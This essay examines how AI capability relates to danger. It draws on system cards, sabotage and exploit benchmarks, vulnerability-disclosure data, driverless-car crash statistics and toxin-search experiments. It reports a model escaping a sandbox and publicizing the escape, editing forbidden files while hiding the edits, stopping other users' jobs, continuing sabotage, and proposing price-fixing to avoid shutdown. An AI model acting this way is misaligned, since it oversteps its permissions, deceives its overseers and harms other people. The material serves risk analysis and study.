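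Every model the paper examines closely behaved worse under pressure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose harmful tools most often, with a score of 79.0% under pressure, and OpenAI's o3 chose them least. When harmful tools were given harmless-sounding names, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools did the same thing and the warnings had not changed. The model seems to have avoided alarming words more than harmful consequences.

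Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was "largely decoupled" from its propensity to choose the harmful tool. This counts against the idea that competence by itself produces bad behaviour, at least among the models of 2025, and fits Huang and colleagues' finding that capability alone could not explain differences in risk. But when capability and propensity are unrelated, better models misbehave about as often as weaker ones, so the danger rises with what the better models can do and what access people give them.

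*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, asks how models fail rather than how often. A model might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing, or by doing something different and senseless each time. To tell these apart, the researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. For a numerical answer, the division looks like this:

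**average squared error = bias² + variance**

**incoherence = variance / average squared error**

Suppose the right number of spare parts to order is 10. An agent that always orders 14 behaves as if it had the wrong target. It has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that orders 6 half the time and 14 the other half behaves as if it had no steady target. Its orders average 10, so its bias is 0 and its incoherence is 1. Both agents have an average squared error of 16.

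In every task and model that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That is evidence against the most frightening reading of Soares's argument, but incoherence is the random share of a model's error, so it can rise even when both random and systematic error fall. Suppose a model starts with 80 units of systematic error and 20 of random error, and better training cuts these to 8 and 10. Incoherence rises from 20% to 56%. Soares could also reply that the study describes failed runs, whereas the steering that worries him would show up in successful ones. Random failures can still be serious,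 since an agent with no steady goal can delete a production database as thoroughly as one with a bad goal.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

The most detailed evidence about a single model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure the company had, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also believed that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

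Anthropic explains this by comparing two mountaineering guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can take them to more dangerous places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. It may also solve problems in ways that a casual observer finds hard to follow. Because it usually works well, people give it more access and check on it less often.

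The comparison makes AI look less risky than it is, because a climber chooses the mountain and accepts the risk, whereas an agent's mistakes can harm people who never hired it. When an Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one test job on a shared server, it stopped all similar jobs, including everyone else's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites. In another case, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the project's change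 history. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups like this in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none from the final version.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unacceptable means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. This partly supports both sides of the 2023 argument. As Christiano expected, people were still choosing the target. But the model also got around permissions and warnings to reach it, which is very close to what Soares meant by wanting. To prevent harm, people needed to control the means as well as the target.

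Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines whether training might have accidentally rewarded the model for gaining resources or influence. AI developers train models in many simulated tasks, known as environments, and reward them for good results. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about each environment and asked it to score the danger out of 100, based on whether the environment encouraged a model to optimise the wider world and whether seeking power would help it earn reward. No environment scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, along with the 0.3% where the automatic scoring kept failing, and found nothing concerning.

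The review is useful evidence that no environment directly taught power-seeking, but an obvious weakness is that a version of the model was assessing its own training. The review also can't rule out less direct routes. According to the same report, rewarding long-range planning could in theory lead a model to seek power later, even if every reward in training was for a harmless result. This is roughly the possibility Soares had in mind, and checking the environments one at a time won't reveal it.

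Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely the company's monitoring and security were to fail if it did. The company rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers a model that misuses its access inside a powerful organisation, for example by tampering with safety research, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic adds that a much more capable model with the same propensities would probably get a higher rating. Protective measures therefore have to improve faster than before to keep risk low as models improve.

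Tests by outsiders complicate the claim that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model. Anthropic reports that external researchers placed models partway through a job in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. Two pre-release versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% and 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When they continued, their output was inconsistent with their written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. None of the models started sabotage unprompted, but they may have recognised that they were in a test. The final version seems to have been better, since the UK's AI Security Institute later found that it continued the sabotage in 2% of cases.

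### Failure rates and stakes

The mountaineering comparison can be written as a product, like the one for danger per use:

**total harm = number of uses × failures per use × average harm per failure**

Competence lowers the middle term, the failure rate, and may raise the other two. Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much the failure rate has fallen. In one test, the model takes over a half-finished job on a simulated live system, with little time and nobody to consult. The easiest way to finish is a destructive action that nobody has authorised. The model fails if it takes a destructive action or gives up without looking properly for a safe alternative.

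*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The rate fell about 31-fold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. If the failure rate in real use fell as steeply and nothing else changed, total harm would drop by about 97%. Total harm would rise only if the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per failure grew more than about 31-fold.

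Use and severity can together grow that much because their increases multiply. Suppose a firm gives the new model ten times as many jobs, and the jobs are important enough that each failure does four times as much harm. If the failure rate stayed the same, total harm would grow 40-fold. Since the failure rate falls by a factor of 31.25, total harm grows by a factor of 1.28. The firm therefore suffers 28% more harm, even though the new model fails far less often.

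The 31-fold figure covers both destructive actions and giving up too easily, which doesn't delete anything. Destructive actions made up 0.3 percentage points of Mythos Preview's 0.8%, and giving up made up the other 0.5. The rate of destructive actions fell by a factor of 83 if all of Opus 4.5's failures were destructive, but by a factor of about eight if only a tenth of them were.

A more realistic test shows a much smaller improvement. Anthropic took records of its own coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each record off just before the destructive step and let different models choose the next action. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of these cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%, which suggests that the rate roughly halved. This comparison is more informative than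 the rates themselves, which are far higher than in ordinary use because every case starts where a model previously went wrong.

| Comparison | Failure rate | Growth in use × severity that would cancel the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, simulated system, all failures | 25.0% to 0.8% | 31-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, simulated system, all failures | 8.2% to 0.8% | 10-fold |
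| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, replayed sessions, destructive actions | 40–48% to 18–25% | About 2-fold |

If the replayed sessions are the better guide, a firm that just doubled its use of the model would suffer about as much harm as before, even if it never gave the model more important work.

Some evidence suggests that, inside Anthropic, use did grow faster than the models' behaviour improved. The company reports that Mythos Preview used its tools recklessly less often than earlier models, yet caused incidents at a higher rate. It attributes the increase mainly to the wider scope of the model's work, and to a lesser extent to slightly worse behaviour in early versions. But Anthropic also reports that every version it used looked safer than Opus 4.6 in tests of propensity. The most likely explanation is that the tests missed something. Anthropic acknowledges that it had difficulty imitating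 long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened, in its automated audits. Some of the increase may therefore have come from a propensity that only showed up in longer and more demanding work.

The better model can still be worth buying even if total harm rises. In the example of the firm with ten times as many jobs, harm per job falls by 87%, because each failure does four times as much harm but failures happen 31 times less often. If each job is worth at least as much as before, the firm gets far more value for each unit of harm. The decision then depends on whether the firm can absorb the failures. If each one wastes a morning's work, the added harm is reasonable for ten times the output. Average harm is a much less useful measure if one failure in a thousand destroys something that nobody can restore, because the firm might never recover.

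The firm also controls how far the stakes rise. It can keep backups, limit an agent on a shared server to its own jobs, or reserve the highest-stakes tasks for people. Anthropic, for example, gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's hacking ability, and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. A firm can decline the riskier uses that competence makes attractive, although rivals who accept the risk may gain an advantage.

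### Later models

Anthropic's later reports show no steady trend in propensity. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the same risk rating as Mythos Preview. It repeated the test with replayed coding sessions, this time letting each model take up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its destructive actions tended to affect more people, for example by changing a shared database instead of the user's own code. Both models were more destructive than the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Such behaviour remained rare, with Anthropic flagging 1–2% of sessions.

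Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and behaved better, but Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and behaved worse. This fits PropensityBench's finding that capability and propensity are largely separate. Training probably explains more of the difference in behaviour than competence does. After the early incidents with Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training environments that penalised destructive shortcuts, and the final version improved.

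Other tests of Mythos 5 were less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute found that when sabotage was already under way, the model continued it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, told the Fable 5 version that only the most profitable agent would avoid being shut down. It competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and was the only model to propose fixing prices. In its reasoning, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it went ahead anyway. It did refuse to commit insurance fraud. In Anthropic's own use, several agents working on mathematics problems with shared resources also began interfering with one another to finish their own problems.

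In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, the level given in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, so the higher rating reflects new doubts about the earlier evidence at least as much as anything new in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that explains the change, lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, a good record with one model would be weak evidence about the next.

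The rating was still low in November for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating and considers such decisions usually good, but complains that they remain "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data without saying in advance what result would change the category. Anthropic is also judging its own product. The rating has moved up twice in 2026 while the models have become more useful, as expected under the common-source claim, but the labels don't show whether the risk grew by a tenth or tenfold.

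## Generality: how training for ordinary work also produces hazardous skills

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model gained this ability from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and the company didn't train it on security tasks. If hazardous skills usually arise this way, value and danger become linked during training, before anyone decides how much access or autonomy to give a model.

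### Why practice at one task improves another

A general model uses the same set of learned numbers, its weights, for every task. Adjusting the weights in training to make the model better at one task often makes it better at others that need similar skills.

Suppose a program crashes when someone enters an unusually long name. To fix it, a programmer has to work out how the code handles strange input, find the line that fails, and reproduce the crash to check the repair. Someone exploiting the flaw does nearly all the same work, then has to turn the crash into control over the machine. That last step is specialised, but it relies on ordinary programming skills, such as keeping track of a computer's memory, and on patience with failed attempts. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's abilities as "inherently dual-use" because the same abilities that help defenders could also speed up attacks.

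Even without security training, the model could learn about hacking from its other training. The internet contains many descriptions of past attacks, and much coding practice consists of fixing bugs, some of which are security flaws. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them with extra coding practice, and compare how well they hack. That would be very expensive with a model as large as Mythos Preview, so most of the evidence is indirect.

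OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in one general-purpose family, including the cheapest, as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, one level higher in cybersecurity, at "Critical". It also called Astra a "major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health", as Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports. Shared skills would produce this pattern, but so would training the models on each subject separately. The hazards also don't all appear together, since none of the GPT-5.6 models reached "High" for speeding up AI research.

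### What Mythos Preview could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

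Real attacks combine many such steps. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

These tests were easier than a real attack. AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

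*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap on a harder skill. On the ExploitGym benchmark, models had two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15. Cheng and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's security testing team, predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI had reported that Astra, with its safeguards off, succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with about 17% for Mythos Preview, although the two companies may have run the test differently. A second company's general model reached similar skills within months, so Mythos Preview's skill is unlikely to have been an accident of Anthropic's training.

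### Measuring general ability

If many tasks draw on the same skills, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, checked this with 77 models from 21 families. They analyzed the models' scores on standard benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. A single combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%.

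*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that these combinations also predicted results on complex tasks outside the original seven benchmarks, and did so more accurately than a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

Comparing models from different years is harder, because they rarely take the same tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It borrows a method from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams. In simplified form, the method assumes:

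**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

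A common factor is weaker evidence for shared skills than it appears. Among pupils aged 5 to 16, reading scores and sprinting speeds rise together because both improve with age, but reading lessons don't make pupils run faster. Later models similarly do better at nearly everything, partly because developers spend more on all of it. The index is also built on the assumption that there is a single main scale, so it can't prove that one exists. The benchmarks behind these results mostly measure ordinary abilities, so they don't show whether hazardous ones improve with them.

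Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, made a more direct comparison by giving 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. Of these, 304 concerned specific hazards and the rest were ordinary science. Ranking the models by the hazard questions alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by the whole set, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be identical. Part of this agreement is automatic because the whole set includes the hazard questions, but they make up only 8% of it. So, at least among these models, greater knowledge of science went with greater knowledge of hazards. The school problem applies here too, because the models' release dates span more than three years.

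### A jump in one domain

If the link were rigid, a model's hacking ability would rise at a fixed rate with its general capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides a partial check. Epoch combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into a cyber version of its index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

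Mythos Preview's lead over the hacking trend doesn't by itself show that hacking skill has stopped rising in step with general capability, because Anthropic reports that the model's general capabilities had also risen faster than before. If the model was 7 months ahead at everything, its hacking skill was exactly what we would expect from the two rising together.

A better reason for doubt is that finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills that may have improved by different amounts. Epoch found a clear leap in exploiting flaws but couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, so defenders may have found more simply because they searched more.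 When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview after other AI scanners, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A startup called AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

A smooth improvement in general skill can also look like a jump in a particular hazard. Suppose an attack takes four steps and a model gets each one right 45% of the time. It completes the attack about 4% of the time (0.45⁴ ≈ 0.041). A better model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack 41% of the time. Less than doubling the success rate at each step therefore raises the success rate for the whole attack tenfold, which is about the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Finding a flaw may take fewer consecutive steps than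 exploiting one, which would explain why earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

If hazardous skills are tightly linked to useful ones, a developer could forecast them from ordinary benchmarks but would have little hope of removing them without damaging the useful ones. A looser link leaves more room for removing them, but a hazard can then arrive well before the general trend suggests. Seven months is a long time at the current pace of AI development, as Anthropic announced three successors to Mythos Preview in the seven months after it came out.

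### Biology

Anthropic compared its general Mythos-class models with sophisticated models built specifically for work on proteins. The test used adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells, and the models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Dyno Therapeutics had developed the candidates and never published them, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The Mythos-class models outperformed the specialised ones, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

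General training had taught the models to predict whether a virus's shell would assemble, a skill that people might otherwise have got only from a specialised tool. The skill helps with gene therapy, and Anthropic warns that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. However, shell assembly is the simplest of the virus's traits to predict, so the result doesn't show that the models can design a working virus.

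Mythos Preview also did well on a design problem that Dyno had given to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Each participant had to use a small set of measurements to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. The model's average score was in the top quarter of human scores on both parts, and above the 90th percentile on prediction, but it didn't beat the best person on either.

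In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. A laboratory tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). OpenAI's experiment also used specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which designs to test.

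In a computer-based test of designing proteins around a given feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, a specialised model. 43.7% of the designs from a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. General models are therefore catching up with specialised ones in protein design and may be about to pass them. They can also read the relevant papers, write the analysis code and explain the result to a beginner, none of which RFdiffusion does.

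Skills like these are far from enough to make a biological weapon. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience to write a full laboratory procedure for producing a virus, a method already published. Graders checked for 18 errors, each of which would have made the procedure fail. People who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and those who used the older Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Nobody produced a procedure without any of them.

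In the same series, people who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used its more capable successor. A rigid link between capability and danger would predict the opposite, but the groups had only 10 to 12 members and the conditions differed slightly, so the result may be due to chance. Experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it saved them meaningful time, mainly by summarising research across several fields, but that its judgement was weak. It proposed overcomplicated methods, presented guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on bad ideas without challenging them. These faults also make it less useful for legitimate research, so a model that overcomes them will probably be both better at science and more dangerous.

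### Knowing something and giving it away

The danger from hazardous knowledge also depends on whether the model will share it. Jin and colleagues measured this with a defence test, in which an AI system played a persistent attacker and pressed each model for hazardous content over five rounds of conversation, in 298 scenarios. They separately scored severity, meaning how usable the harmful content was when a model complied. The defence and severity scores both run from 0 to 100.

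| Model | Biology questions correct | Chemistry questions correct | Defence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% | 65.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 96.3 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 89.9 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 60.2 | 74.3 |

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same overall knowledge scores, but their defence scores were 30 points apart. Among OpenAI's models, knowledge and defence improved together. GPT-5.5 scores far higher on knowledge than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that knowledge is much harder to extract. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity.

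Those figures are evidence against the idea that a model's danger depends only on how much knowledge it has. The models with more knowledge even tended to have stronger defences around it. But 12 models are too few to settle much. None of the three correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the plausible range for the correlation between knowledge and defence runs from almost zero (0.02) to very strong (0.88).

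The defence scores also measure products, which may include filters outside the model. Three of the Claude models returned empty replies in 68–79% of turns, probably because a filter on Anthropic's servers had removed the text, and Jin and colleagues counted empty replies as safe. When they kept only the scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 always replied, its defence score fell from 89.9 to 69.4. The AI judge also gave higher scores than human experts did, by about 24 points on defence, so the scores are better for ranking models than for judging how safe any of them is.

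The two parts of the study fit together if ordinary and hazardous knowledge both come from the same underlying capability. General training raised both kinds of knowledge together in nearly every case, while the amount of hazardous knowledge a determined user could get depended largely on each company's safeguards. In all three families with several models, the harmful answers that got past the safeguards were more usable in the latest model than in the earliest.

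### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use hacking skill too. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and aims to find flaws in important software before attackers do. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports.

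Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks attacks, points out in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that on that date Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed. The firm also doubts the 94% figure because curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. By the end of November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed repairs for 629, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

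The ledger understates the benefit because it covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German AI news site, notes that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even so, the figures show that the bottleneck comes after discovery. AI can produce thousands of reports in a few weeks, but volunteers often have to check each one and write and release a fix, which every user then has to install.

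Attackers have so far used few of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the exploited share of all flaws recorded in 2026 has stayed at about 1.4%. On this evidence, AI has helped people looking for flaws more than people exploiting them. A VulnCheck researcher took the same view in Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

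A stable share of exploited flaws is less reassuring when the total is growing. The catalogue gained 48,150 entries in 2025 and more than 100,000 by mid-November 2026, an increase VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI-assisted searching. If attackers exploited 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to about 1,400. The share is also hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, does not calculate it, because the number of entries grew partly when more organisations gained the right to file them. If many of the extra entries are trivial, the share of serious flaws that attackers exploit could be rising even while the overall share stays stable.

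The comparison also covers a period when attackers had less access than defenders. For its first months, the strongest hacking model was available only to selected partners, and few of the 2026 flaws have been public for long. Epoch AI expects that if such hacking abilities became widely available, people would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how quickly attackers exploited newly published software flaws. OpenEMR is free software for medical records, used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws and set up decoy copies of the software to watch for attacks. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. Baines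 doesn't attribute the attacks to AI, and people with ordinary tools may have carried them out. A clinic that installed updates once a month could have been exposed for weeks, even though defenders had found the flaws first.

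## Kinds of AI whose usefulness and danger do not match

Training a model to repair software also teaches it much of what an attacker needs. Some kinds of AI are very useful but not very dangerous, and a few are dangerous but worth little to anyone. The table below sorts examples by how much users gain from them and how much serious harm to expect, compared with what people would use instead.

| | Low danger | High danger |
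|---|---|---|
| **High value** | Protein-structure prediction, driverless cars on city streets | General agents with access to live systems |
| **Low value** | Chess programs, robotic lawn mowers | Software that searches for poisons, apps that make fake nude images of real people |

If the common-source claim had no exceptions, the top-left and bottom-right cells would be empty. Comparison with alternatives matters most for driverless cars. Any car can kill someone, so a driverless car counts as low-danger only if it is safer than a human driver.

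### Protein-structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Tribulations and future opportunities for artificial intelligence in precision medicine*, a medical review, suggests that this could revolutionise drug discovery, because a chemist who knows a protein's shape can look for a molecule that fits it. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the company Insilico Medicine used AlphaFold's database of predicted structures to develop a possible drug for liver cancer, according to *Role of AI in empowering and redefining the oncology care landscape*.

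Because AlphaFold lacks autonomy and generality, it can't contact anyone, run an experiment or write software. Access is one of the factors multiplied to give danger per use, and AlphaFold's is close to zero. Misuse is possible, since a predicted structure might help someone studying a toxin, but that person would still have to do almost all the work.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but to develop a medicine, someone still has to make a molecule and test it, first in cells and eventually in patients. It is safe partly because people still have to do most of the valuable work. An AI that chose the target, designed the molecule and ordered the laboratory work would be worth far more to a drug company, but it would also be more dangerous.

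### Driverless cars

Driverless cars, which lack only generality, are a harder test because they act without anyone's approval, in traffic, where mistakes can kill.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone and 58 that caused serious injury or death. It reports about 180 and three for its own cars, which is 82% and 95% fewer. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

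The improvement was largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88, because a carefully driven car can avoid pulling out in front of someone but can do less about a driver who hits it from behind.

Waymo is assessing its own product, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies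 because they don't publish their mileage, so the evidence covers only Waymo.

Value and safety rise together in self-driving cars because passengers pay for good driving, which is also most of what keeps people safe. Better driving also doesn't make a car better at skills that could cause other kinds of harm, such as hacking or chemistry.

Wider use can even reduce total harm. Human drivers would have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's cars have 0.67. Some robotaxi miles don't replace human driving, since the cars travel empty between passengers and some passengers would otherwise have taken a train. But total injury crashes still fall as long as more than about 18% of robotaxi miles (0.67 ÷ 3.77) replace ordinary driving, even if no crashes would have happened without the other miles.

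Removing the driver may also be safer than keeping one as a supervisor. IIHS points out that in partly automated cars, monotony wears down drivers' attention and many drivers trust the system too much. This is a reason to doubt that every step towards autonomy adds danger, although IIHS doesn't say which of the two kinds of car is safer.

The evidence is weaker for freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into an active construction closure on 5 November, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

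Nobody was hurt when three cars made the same mistake on the same day, but the incidents point to a risk that an average crash rate can miss. Human drivers have different weaknesses from one another, whereas a flaw in shared software can affect a whole fleet at once. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software also keeps changing, so its past miles are an imperfect guide to how the cars drive now. He added that remote staff step in when the cars have problems, so the cars are less autonomous than they appear.

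### Dangerous systems that few people would pay for

In 2022 the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that someone could use its software to look for poisons instead of medicines. Within hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Some were known chemical weapons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) presented the experiment, which took place entirely on a computer, as a warning.

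*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes that the experiment that generated 40,000 molecules showed how easily someone could redirect such software. It didn't show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested them. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much closer a list of molecules would bring anyone to a weapon. Chemical weapons existed long before AI, and an attacker who already knows of one may not need new molecules.

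The software was competent in only one field and had no autonomy, so the study is good evidence that misuse doesn't require autonomy or generality. It is much weaker evidence that a system can be dangerous without being valuable. A list of poisons has almost no legitimate market, but software that predicts what a molecule will do in the body has a large one, partly because drug companies need to avoid toxic molecules. The bottom-right cell contains one use of a system whose ordinary use belongs in the top row.

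Apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image are a better example. They need no autonomy or generality, and little competence, because a crude picture can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake. The customer gains very little compared with the harm to the person in the picture, who never consented.

A company that sells realistic photo editing can refuse to make fake nudes of real people and still keep most of its legitimate business, such as showing shoppers how a coat would look on them. A company that refused to help anyone look for software flaws, by contrast, would turn away many of its best customers. Image models could also become far more useful to film studios without making each fake nude much more harmful. The number of fake nudes depends more on who can use the tools and whether the tools block such requests than on how capable the models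 are.

### Harm from doing a job badly

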